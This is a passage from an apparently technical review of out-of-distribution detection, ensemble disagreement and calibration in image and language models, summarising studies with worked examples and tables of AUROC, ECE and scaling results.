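An early test of this idea used a hard near-OOD problem, with CIFAR-100's hundred classes as familiar and CIFAR-10's ten as unfamiliar. The best earlier AUROC was about 0.85. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took one already trained to classify ImageNet-21K images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, it reached an AUROC of 0.955, and a version with extra convolutional layers reached 0.962. The researchers scored about 0.96 when they tried the task by eye.

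Plots of the activations suggest how pretraining helped. In a small network trained only on CIFAR-100, the activations for automobiles, which are not a CIFAR-100 class, overlapped with those for sunflowers and turtles. The pretrained transformer separated the three even before fine-tuning, but Mahalanobis distance distinguished the automobiles as unfamiliar only after fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the transformer's activations, using one example image from each unfamiliar class. This raised the AUROC to 0.987, so the activations contained information about the difference that Mahalanobis distance had not used.

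Model size only partly explained how well networks detected unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues tested two convolutional networks with the same pretraining data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the larger network had a higher AUROC than the smaller one (0.901 versus 0.817). With the sets swapped, its AUROC was slightly lower (0.946 versus 0.955). A vision transformer with far fewer parameters than the larger convolutional network beat it in both directions. For text, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) had already reported that pretrained transformers were surprisingly good at detecting unfamiliar examples.

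Barkley and colleagues tested whether good near-OOD detection still requires fine-tuning on labelled data, as these results had suggested. They evaluated 59 pairings of a pretrained network with a detection task, 51 for images and 8 for text, and left the networks' weights unchanged. They used two detectors, the label-free Mahalanobis distance and the more complex ReSCOPED. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 with the large version of DINOv3, a family of image networks that learn without labels. That is close to the fine-tuned transformer's result.

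The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes, and its two rows average the results on SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Detector | Small | Base | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
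| CIFAR-10, house numbers | ReSCOPED | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | Mahalanobis | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ReSCOPED | 0.614 | 0.834 | 0.882 |

Both detectors improved greatly on the near-OOD tests as the network grew. House numbers became slightly harder to detect but remained easy at every size. On ImageNet-200, the simple detector led by 0.093 with the small network, the complex one led by 0.037 with the base network, and the two differed by only 0.005 with the large network. In the CIFAR tests, the spread of the familiar images increased with network size, but the unfamiliar ones moved away from them even faster.

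Results for text were similar but less uniform. The CLINC150 dataset contains requests to a virtual assistant, some of which fall outside the services it offers. As the Qwen3 language model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.856 to 0.903 on these requests, and ReSCOPED did almost as well. In the other test, the familiar texts were film reviews and the unfamiliar ones came from unrelated collections. ReSCOPED rose from 0.764 to 0.949 on this test, while Mahalanobis distance rose only from 0.939 to 0.951. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reached 0.965 with Mahalanobis distance, so a large model is not necessary for detecting that a text comes from a very different source.

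### What larger networks still miss

Li and colleagues are much less optimistic about the effect of size. They compared twelve image networks, from ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which has roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the FPR@95 was 83% for ResNet-18, 77% for ResNet-50 and 56% for the largest network.

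Li and colleagues also trained their oracle, a linear classifier that sees the unfamiliar images in advance, on each network's features. Even with the largest network, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1. They call this error irreducible because they think no method that uses the same features could remove it. The error fell extremely slowly as network size increased. The best of six ordinary scores also performed worse than the oracle for every network, and irrelevant features still accounted for much of that gap.

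A wider comparison of 54 networks used only MSP. AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, networks with similar accuracy differed more in AUROC, and pretraining data mattered more.

The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Barkley and colleagues' best average on ImageNet-200 was 0.887, an error of 0.113. That error could easily include the irreducible error that Li and colleagues describe, although the test images differ.

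Another difference is that Barkley and colleagues measured the gap between two detectors, while Li and colleagues measured the gap between detectors and an oracle. Suppose two detectors score 0.61 and 0.71 with a small network and 0.88 and 0.89 with a large one, while an oracle scores 0.95 with the large network. The choice of detector hardly matters with the large network, but both detectors still miss differences that the features contain.

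The same family of networks can look excellent or poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, depending on the test images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a DINOv3 network with 7 billion parameters on their mislabelled ImageNet photographs, adding only a linear classifier on top. With its best detector, it accepted 64.4% of them as familiar, compared with 80.2% for a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. These results suggest that a network almost 300 times as large removes only a fifth of the misses, whereas tests on CIFAR alone might suggest that larger networks have nearly solved the problem.

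### When pretraining has included the unfamiliar data

Earlier training on the "unfamiliar" classes probably helped EVA02-L on SSB-hard, and it complicates these comparisons too. Fort and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data for a transformer that had already been trained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-21K includes most of the CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks, so the transformer had already been trained to recognise them.

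One control gives a rough idea of how much this helped. A transformer pretrained without labels reached an AUROC of 0.888, while one pretrained with labels reached 0.931, with its fine-tuning stopped early so that the two would have about the same accuracy. The transformer pretrained without labels still beat the earlier record of 0.85, so the gain did not depend entirely on learning the names of the unfamiliar classes. But the labels probably account for a good part of the remaining gain.

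Earlier exposure can also make detection worse. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) studied images that appeared in a network's pretraining data but fell outside its final task. Detection was much worse when the pretraining method left these images hard to separate with a linear boundary. The paper recommends detecting them from the pretrained features, without using the final task's decision boundaries.

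A more direct mistake is to train a network on a class and then count that class as unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports one case in which this produced an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than chance, because the detector's examples of familiar data included the supposedly unfamiliar class. When the researchers left the class out of training, the AUROC rose to 0.911. They then checked 24 standard benchmark pairs for signs of this mistake and flagged only one, which was hard for other reasons, so the mistake does not explain the usual benchmark results.

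With language models, researchers often can't tell whether such overlap exists. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination, where test items appear word for word in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where they appear as paraphrases or with altered prompts. A search for identical strings can miss the paraphrases. Some methods use a model's probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data, but the paper cites evidence that these signals become much less informative at the scale of pretraining.

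*Critical Confabulation* (2025) avoided such methods because studies had found that they often did no better than guessing. It used OLMo-2, a language model whose training data are public, and searched those data directly. The paper counted a document as seen if the search found at least 100 matches, and 21% of the documents met that standard.

Exposure also comes in degrees, which a label of "seen" or "unseen" would hide. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces a contamination score that is close to 100% for datasets a model trained on. But some datasets that never appeared in training scored as high as 60%, because the training data contained closely related text. For example, models trained on large collections of books had seen much text that resembled the Colonial Memories dataset, though not the dataset itself.

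As training data come to cover most public text and images, an input can be called "out-of-distribution" only relative to a specified distribution. In the CIFAR-10 test by Barkley and colleagues, the detector compared each image with a sample of CIFAR-10, not with the roughly 1.7 billion images used to train DINOv3. A photograph of a bottle counted as unfamiliar because CIFAR-10 has no bottles, although DINOv3's training images almost certainly included many. The results show that larger networks make it easier to tell whether an input belongs to a specified collection, which is useful for a bank whose assistant should handle only banking questions. They are much weaker evidence about whether a network can detect inputs outside its own training distribution, and broader training leaves fewer clear examples for testing that ability.

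### Disagreement among larger language models

Distance scores need a sample of familiar inputs, and it is hard to collect one that represents most public text. Ensemble disagreement can be measured without such a sample. If separately trained language models predict different next words, their training has not determined which word comes next, and this holds even if no one can describe the training data.

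Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how this disagreement changes with model size. They made 72 comparisons among public models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, and trained a family of small models that read text one byte at a time. Most ensembles had two or three members. The test text came from an August 2026 web crawl, to reduce overlap with the models' training data.

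Their analysis starts from the average loss L̄ of the individual models, where loss is the negative log-probability of the text that actually follows. Some of this loss, E, would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is epistemic if the models are well calibrated, and they found only small calibration errors. If L_ens is the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction, then

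L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

The first term on the right is the visible part, the error that combining the models removes. Combining the models by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1 makes the visible part depend only on how much their predictions differ. The second term is the invisible part, the error that remains in the combined prediction, including mistakes all the models share.

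Suppose the next word is "yes" with a true probability of 90%, and two models give it 50% and 70%. Their average loss is 0.567. Their combined prediction is 60.4%, which has a loss of 0.546, and E is 0.325. The visible part of the avoidable error is therefore 0.567 − 0.546 = 0.021, and the invisible part is 0.546 − 0.325 = 0.221. The models differ by 20 points, but both are far too low, so their disagreement accounts for only 9% of the avoidable error.

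Across model families, the visible part fell approximately as N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size thus reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. The invisible part fell faster in every family, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33.

The Delphi family includes three separately trained models at each size. Its exponents are 0.200 for the visible part and 0.326 for the invisible part, so with ten times as many parameters, the visible part should be 10^−0.200 = 0.63 times as large and the invisible part 10^−0.326 = 0.47 times as large. The table applies these factors to the Delphi models with 1 billion parameters. Its values are in thousandths of a natural-log unit per byte of text.

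| | 1.0 billion, measured | Ten times larger, calculated | 9.7 billion, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible part | 25.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Invisible part | 240.8 | 113.7 | 112.8 |
| Visible share | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% |

The larger models were among those used to fit the exponents, so the close match is not a successful forecast. As model size increases, disagreement among the models shrinks but captures a growing share of their error. Even at 9.7 billion parameters, about seven eighths of the avoidable error does not show up as disagreement, so agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right.

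These shares depend on E, which nobody can measure directly. The table uses an estimate of 0.317 units per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. For the public families, the visible share would stop growing only if E were about 0.20 or lower, so the upward trend seems fairly reliable. The amount of growth is much less certain, and the projected visible share for a Delphi model with a trillion parameters ranges from 11% to 25%.

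Lower disagreement does not necessarily make detection worse, because a detector only has to rank inputs. Suppose disagreement falls from 25 to 16 on ordinary text and from 75 to 48 on chess games. It is still three times as high on chess games, so a threshold between the two values can separate them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement on chess games, folk tunes in text notation, chemical structures and formal mathematical proofs. Disagreement was higher on these than on ordinary web text, sometimes several times as high, and it also fell as models grew, though not always at the same rate. They did not report how well disagreement separates these texts from ordinary ones, and some of the models may have been trained on similar material.

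They did test whether disagreement shows where in a text a model is most mistaken, using a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. For the largest models in four public families, disagreement accounted for 27% to 54% of the variation in error on new text, compared with 10% to 27% for the entropy of a single model's prediction. In the small byte-level models, entropy predicted error better than disagreement at every size.

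In the byte-level models, disagreement changed little once training exceeded 25 bytes of text per parameter, although the contraction argument implies that it should vanish as data accumulate. The slow decline with model size may come from words that are hard to predict, since disagreement about them persisted as models grew, while disagreement about easy words disappeared quickly.

### Why late-branching ensembles see less

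Training several large language models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper method is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their byte-level models and found that the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate training, was approximately

0.857 × (b / T)^0.445

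where b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total. If a pair splits halfway through, it saves a quarter of the training work but loses 63% of the disagreement. If it splits with a tenth of the training left, it saves 45% and loses 82%.

The copies share their initial weights and early updates, so any mistake established before the split is likely to appear in both. When the copies separated almost at the start, the correlation between their final weights was between 0.37 and 0.58, depending on model size. When they separated after 125 of 200 units of training, it was between 0.94 and 0.97. Copies that separate late can therefore agree on an unfamiliar input because of their shared training, even if separately trained models would have disagreed.

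Many ensembles of language models share even more, because engineers make them by adding small trainable adapters to one finished model. In these tests, pairs of adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as full copies that split at the same point. This may be why Feng and colleagues gained nothing from an ensemble of five guard models, if all five started from the same pretrained model.

Rewarding the copies for disagreeing did not solve the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward after a late split, and disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level. But the individual models became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit to the combined prediction. Most of the added disagreement came from new errors, not from errors that had previously gone undetected.

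The resources used to train an ensemble's models separately could instead be used to train one larger model. On recent web text, the larger model usually had the lower loss, though the gap narrowed as size increased. On the specialised texts, where disagreement was higher, the ensemble often had the lower loss. The scaling laws predict that ensembles will also do better on ordinary text at large enough sizes, but the forecasts are very uncertain. For a pair of Pythia models trained on a fixed amount of data, the predicted crossover is anywhere between about 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per model.

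## Comparisons across model sizes: calibration

Most people use one large model, not an ensemble, so they depend on that model's own confidence. If larger models have a lower expected calibration error (ECE), there are three possible reasons. They may assign lower confidence to the answers they get wrong. Their confidence may stay the same while their accuracy rises to match it. Or their developers may have changed the training recipe, in which case a small model trained with the new recipe would have improved too.

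ECE alone can't distinguish between these explanations. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Here are three invented models that answer the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Average confidence in wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 50 | 90% every time | 90% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Large | 85 | 90% every time | 90% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
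| Small, better hedging | 50 | 90% for half, 10% for half | 18% | 0 | 0.90 |

The large model's ECE is an eighth of the small model's, but its confidence in wrong answers is the same. A system that accepts every answer with a confidence above 80% accepts all 15 of the large model's errors. The third model gets 45 of its 50 high-confidence answers right and 5 of its 50 low-confidence ones, so the system accepts only 5 of the third model's errors, although that model answers far fewer questions correctly than the large one.

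### Image networks of different sizes

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found a weak trend in the same direction, clearest after temperature scaling had removed each network's general over- or underconfidence. In BiT, a family of residual networks, a 50-layer network trained only on ImageNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019, while a version with 101 layers and three times the width had an ECE of 0.027.

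The larger networks were also more accurate, which usually mattered more than their worse calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks in a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The larger one had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and an ECE 0.009 higher. Its total penalty for wrong and declined answers was lower at every fixed penalty they tried, provided that the system declined no more than 70% of the images.

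On corrupted images, the relation between size and calibration reversed in most families. Calibration generally worsened as blur, pixelation and other corruptions grew stronger, but more slowly in larger networks. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such benefit from doubling a network's width, though they tried only that change.

Better accuracy could explain much of the larger networks' advantage, since accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on the shifted images. For example, corruption might lower a small network's accuracy from 76% to 40% and its mean confidence from 76% to 55%, leaving it overconfident by 15 points. If a large network's accuracy fell from 84% to 60% and its mean confidence from 84% to 70%, it would be overconfident by 10 points. The large network would be better calibrated because its accuracy fell less (24 points compared with 36), even though its confidence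 also fell less (14 points compared with 21).

Size also did not explain the differences between families. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT networks, and changing a BiT network's size did not close the gap. More pretraining data did not close it either. The 50-layer BiT network's ECE stayed between 0.018 and 0.019 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture causes the gap.

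These comparisons involve small numbers, and the estimate of ECE has a bias that depends on accuracy. In a bin of n predictions, the expected squared gap between accuracy and confidence is too large by

(Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C]) / n

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. If all the confidences in a bin of 400 are about equal, this is p(1 − p) / 400 for an accuracy of p. A perfectly calibrated network will then typically appear to be off by 2.5 points in a bin with 50% accuracy, but by only 1.5 points in one with 90% accuracy. That difference is as large as the one between the two BiT networks in the cost comparison. Among BiT networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate ones had a higher or a lower ECE. Since the bias favours accurate networks, it can't explain why larger ones looked worse on clean images, but it may slightly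 exaggerate their advantage on corrupted ones.

### Newer networks that start underconfident

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin). On ImageNet, ConvNeXt got 86.2% of the images right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while ViT got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. The newer networks were worse calibrated because they were underconfident.

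Under distribution shift, calibration worsened in the older networks, as earlier studies had found, but improved in the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers later collected using ImageNet's original procedure, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones. Stronger corruption also lowered the newer networks' ECE, even as their accuracy fell.

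A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. This makes a calibrated network overconfident, but it can bring an underconfident one closer to calibration. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and a mean confidence of 77% on familiar images, and is underconfident at every level, so its ECE is 0.09. A shift then lowers its accuracy to 70%. If its confidence falls to 68%, its ECE improves to 0.02. If its confidence stays at 77%, the network becomes overconfident by 7 points, but its ECE still improves to 0.07. A stable or falling ECE therefore doesn't prove that the network's confidence responded to the shift.

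Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, which makes the comparison between newer and older networks fairer. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of corruption, where the initial underconfidence had helped offset overconfidence. Hekler and colleagues still report that the corrected newer networks had a lower ECE than the corrected older ones under severe shift. Initial underconfidence therefore accounts for only part of the newer networks' advantage.

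This study provides little evidence about size because it tested each design at only one size. It does show that training matters. The BEiT and ViT networks were both "base" transformers that divide images into patches of the same size, but BEiT had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation. Roschewitz and colleagues had found a similar effect from combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which improves calibration under shift but often worsens it on familiar images.

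The newer networks lost this behaviour when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them to classify skin lesions. Corrupting the images then raised ECE along with the error rate in all four designs they tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. A hospital that fine-tunes a newer network on its own images therefore can't assume the ImageNet results will carry over.

### Stated confidence in language models

Language models give the clearest example of accuracy rising with model size to match a confidence that stays the same. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions.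 The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 family.

| Parameters | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | ARC: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
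| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) falls at nearly every step up in model size, even though the larger models don't express more doubt. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both datasets. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by 56 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level on that dataset, their average confidence rose from about 86% to 91%.

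The rise in AUROC shows that the larger Qwen models were also somewhat better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. But the trend isn't general. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right with an ECE of 0.068, and its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors.

To test what happens when the questions change, Shen also chose a confidence threshold for each of several models that kept errors on ARC within 20%, then applied it to TruthfulQA. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got 21.3% of the answers it gave wrong, and the 7-billion-parameter one 30.8%. Both models answered 99.8% of the questions, so these are nearly the models' overall error rates, and the larger model came closer to the limit because it was more accurate overall.

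With a threshold fitted on 200 TruthfulQA questions, the 14-billion-parameter model did better, answering 43.6% of the test questions with an error rate of 14.2%, compared with 21.5% overall. It was the only one of the 11 models for which 200 questions were enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 20% on that dataset. The guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same distribution.

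The smallest models can also be harder to correct. Temperature scaling divides the logit of the stated confidence by a positive number, so it cannot move the confidence across 50%. If a model always states more than 50% confidence and gets 22.4% of its answers right, no temperature can reduce its ECE below 0.276. The smallest Qwen model reached 0.283 on TruthfulQA. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit, reduced this to 0.060 but left the ranking of the answers unchanged.

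### Models compared at equal accuracy

One way to test for better hedging is to compare models of different sizes on questions where they are equally accurate. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) did this with three models, using only subjects such as physics, chemistry and health from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They measured confidence with linear probes trained on easy questions. The table shows results on the whole test from probes that read the activations before the model answers. A lower Brier score is better.

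| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 36.6% | 0.552 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 52.6% | 0.453 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 68.0% | 0.219 |

These results suggest that confidence estimates improve with model size. Hager and colleagues then kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly (780) or all three answered incorrectly (656), which gave every model an accuracy of 54.3%. On these questions, the Brier score instead worsened with each increase in size.

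The comparison covers only three models, each from a different family, so their training may explain the order as well as their size does. The selection also leaves out questions that only some of the models could answer, which are probably the ones where doubt is most useful.

The probes may also be responsible. All three models got more than 90% of the easy training questions right, which left the probes few errors to learn from. When Hager and colleagues trained the probes on activations from deliberately impaired models, for example with random units switched off, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with size. The larger models may therefore have contained the relevant information while the ordinary probes failed to learn it. If so, better models are harder to calibrate in practice because they make fewer mistakes to learn from.

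The calibration tests by Finlay and colleagues include a similar comparison. Both of their trained models got about 5% of the SimpleQA questions right, but the larger one had the higher ECE. That is only one pair of models on one dataset, but it too gives no sign that larger models express more doubt about questions they can't answer.

### Agreement among answers

The agreement among a model's sampled answers can also rise with size. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) asked eight vision-language models about radiology images and drew 20 answers to each question. Their main measure, adaptive calibration error (ACE), resembles ECE but puts an equal number of predictions in each bin.

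| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.303 |
| InternVL3 | 2 billion | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.231 |
| InternVL3 | 8 billion | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.202 |
| InternVL3 | 38 billion | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.237 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7 billion | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.226 |
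| LLaVA-NeXT | 34 billion | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.293 |

In the Qwen family, accuracy and confidence both rose by about 9 points between the smallest and the largest model, so the gap between them stayed the same. The larger LLaVA-NeXT model was 4 points more accurate than the smaller one and 11 points more confident. Larger models in these two families gave the same answer more consistently, including when that answer was wrong.

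Byun and colleagues compared neighbouring model sizes 15 times. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 comparisons and worse in 7. ACE rose by 0.012 on average, a slight deterioration. The comparisons are not independent, because they cover only five increases in size, each measured on three groupings of the questions. The results rule out a large and consistent benefit from size on these tests, but not a small one.

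*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 language models, whose known sizes ranged from 7 to 123 billion parameters. Confidence usually changed very little when a model gave an answer with a different meaning. Sensitivity to meaning and two related measures of consistency improved slightly with size on average, but the trend often differed between methods and between model families.

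### Why base models can be calibrated at any size

A base model, which has only gone through pretraining, can have well-calibrated confidence even when it is small and often wrong. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. On two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

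Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its most common answer a probability of 70% on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The part of its loss that depends on this probability averages

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

If a model whose answers are right 60% of the time lowered the probability it assigns them to 60%, its average log loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

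A model can make this adjustment only if, before writing the first word, it can estimate how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a mathematics problem that takes many reasoning steps. As this account predicts, base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. They were underconfident, because the most common final answer was nearly always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

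The argument also depends on training with the ordinary prediction loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences. In a comparison of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and a version trained on sample answers were better calibrated than a third trained on both sample answers and preferences between answers. Because all three are the same size, this is good evidence that the training method alone can change calibration.

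Shen's small models may have been so overconfident partly because they were instruction-tuned and stated their confidence as a number. By contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models with a billion parameters or fewer spread their answers roughly in proportion to each answer's chance of being right, on questions of a kind that pretraining covers. Their theory does not extend to unfamiliar questions, so they expect that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA.

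### Long texts

When a base model writes a long text, its output can lead it away from its training distribution, because it was pretrained on text by people but is now continuing its own text, including any odd words it has produced. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of a model's predictions during generation to its average loss on human text. The two are equal in a calibrated model. In the base models they tested, entropy rose above the loss as the generated text grew longer.

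They use a simple model to predict how scale affects this. Suppose the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and that a model goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. After m training tokens, the probability of producing such a token is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. More data hardly helps because it keeps adding new rare tokens. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33.

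The measurements came close to these predictions. In four model families with up to about 70 billion parameters, calibration error scaled with model size with an exponent of about −0.05 on encyclopedia articles and stories, and about −0.3 on code. A tenfold increase in size would reduce the error by 11% on text and by half on code. Cao and colleagues found that calibration on text improved faster with size in newer families than in older ones, with exponents of about −0.13 and 0. They suspect that changes in the training data explain the difference.

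### Very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, tests the calibration of the most capable models as well as their accuracy. Scale Labs computes a root-mean-square calibration error from the confidence each model states. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more.

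Accuracy on this test has risen so fast that calibration error could fall a long way without models getting any better at hedging. Hager and colleagues note that the leading models got less than 10% of the questions right when the test came out. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer, right or wrong, would have a calibration error of more than 80 points at an accuracy below 10%, but 34.5 points at an accuracy of 55.5%.

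## Evidence from deployed systems and streams of inputs

Computing any of these calibration errors requires knowing which answers were right. The operator of a deployed system seldom knows this when its inputs start to change. But the system receives many inputs, and a change too small to notice in a single input can be obvious across a thousand.

Suppose a detection score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar inputs, and a new camera raises the mean to 0.1. The score then has an AUROC of only 0.528, so it is almost useless for judging single inputs. But the average of a batch of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the shift is easier to detect in larger batches. The table shows how often an alarm that goes off for 5% of unchanged batches would detect the new camera.

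| Inputs in the batch | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of detecting the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 94% |

The calculation assumes independent inputs, and a thousand consecutive video frames contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs. The alarm also doesn't identify which inputs are unfamiliar, because the average rises by 0.1 whether every score rises by 0.1 or a tenth of the scores rise by 1.

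### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of applying such tests to images. The best one overall used the classifier that was already in place. It has three steps:

1. Run held-out familiar images and unlabelled new images through the classifier and record the softmax probabilities.
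2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
3. Raise an alarm if any class differs significantly. With ten classes, each test has to pass at the 0.5% level to keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

The tests used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with changes that included added noise, rotation and the removal of one class. The table gives the share of tests that detected the change.

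| New images | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Some detectable changes were harmless. When the familiar images showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other, the test detected the change but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently. To check whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then labelling only the inputs it classifies as new with the most confidence.

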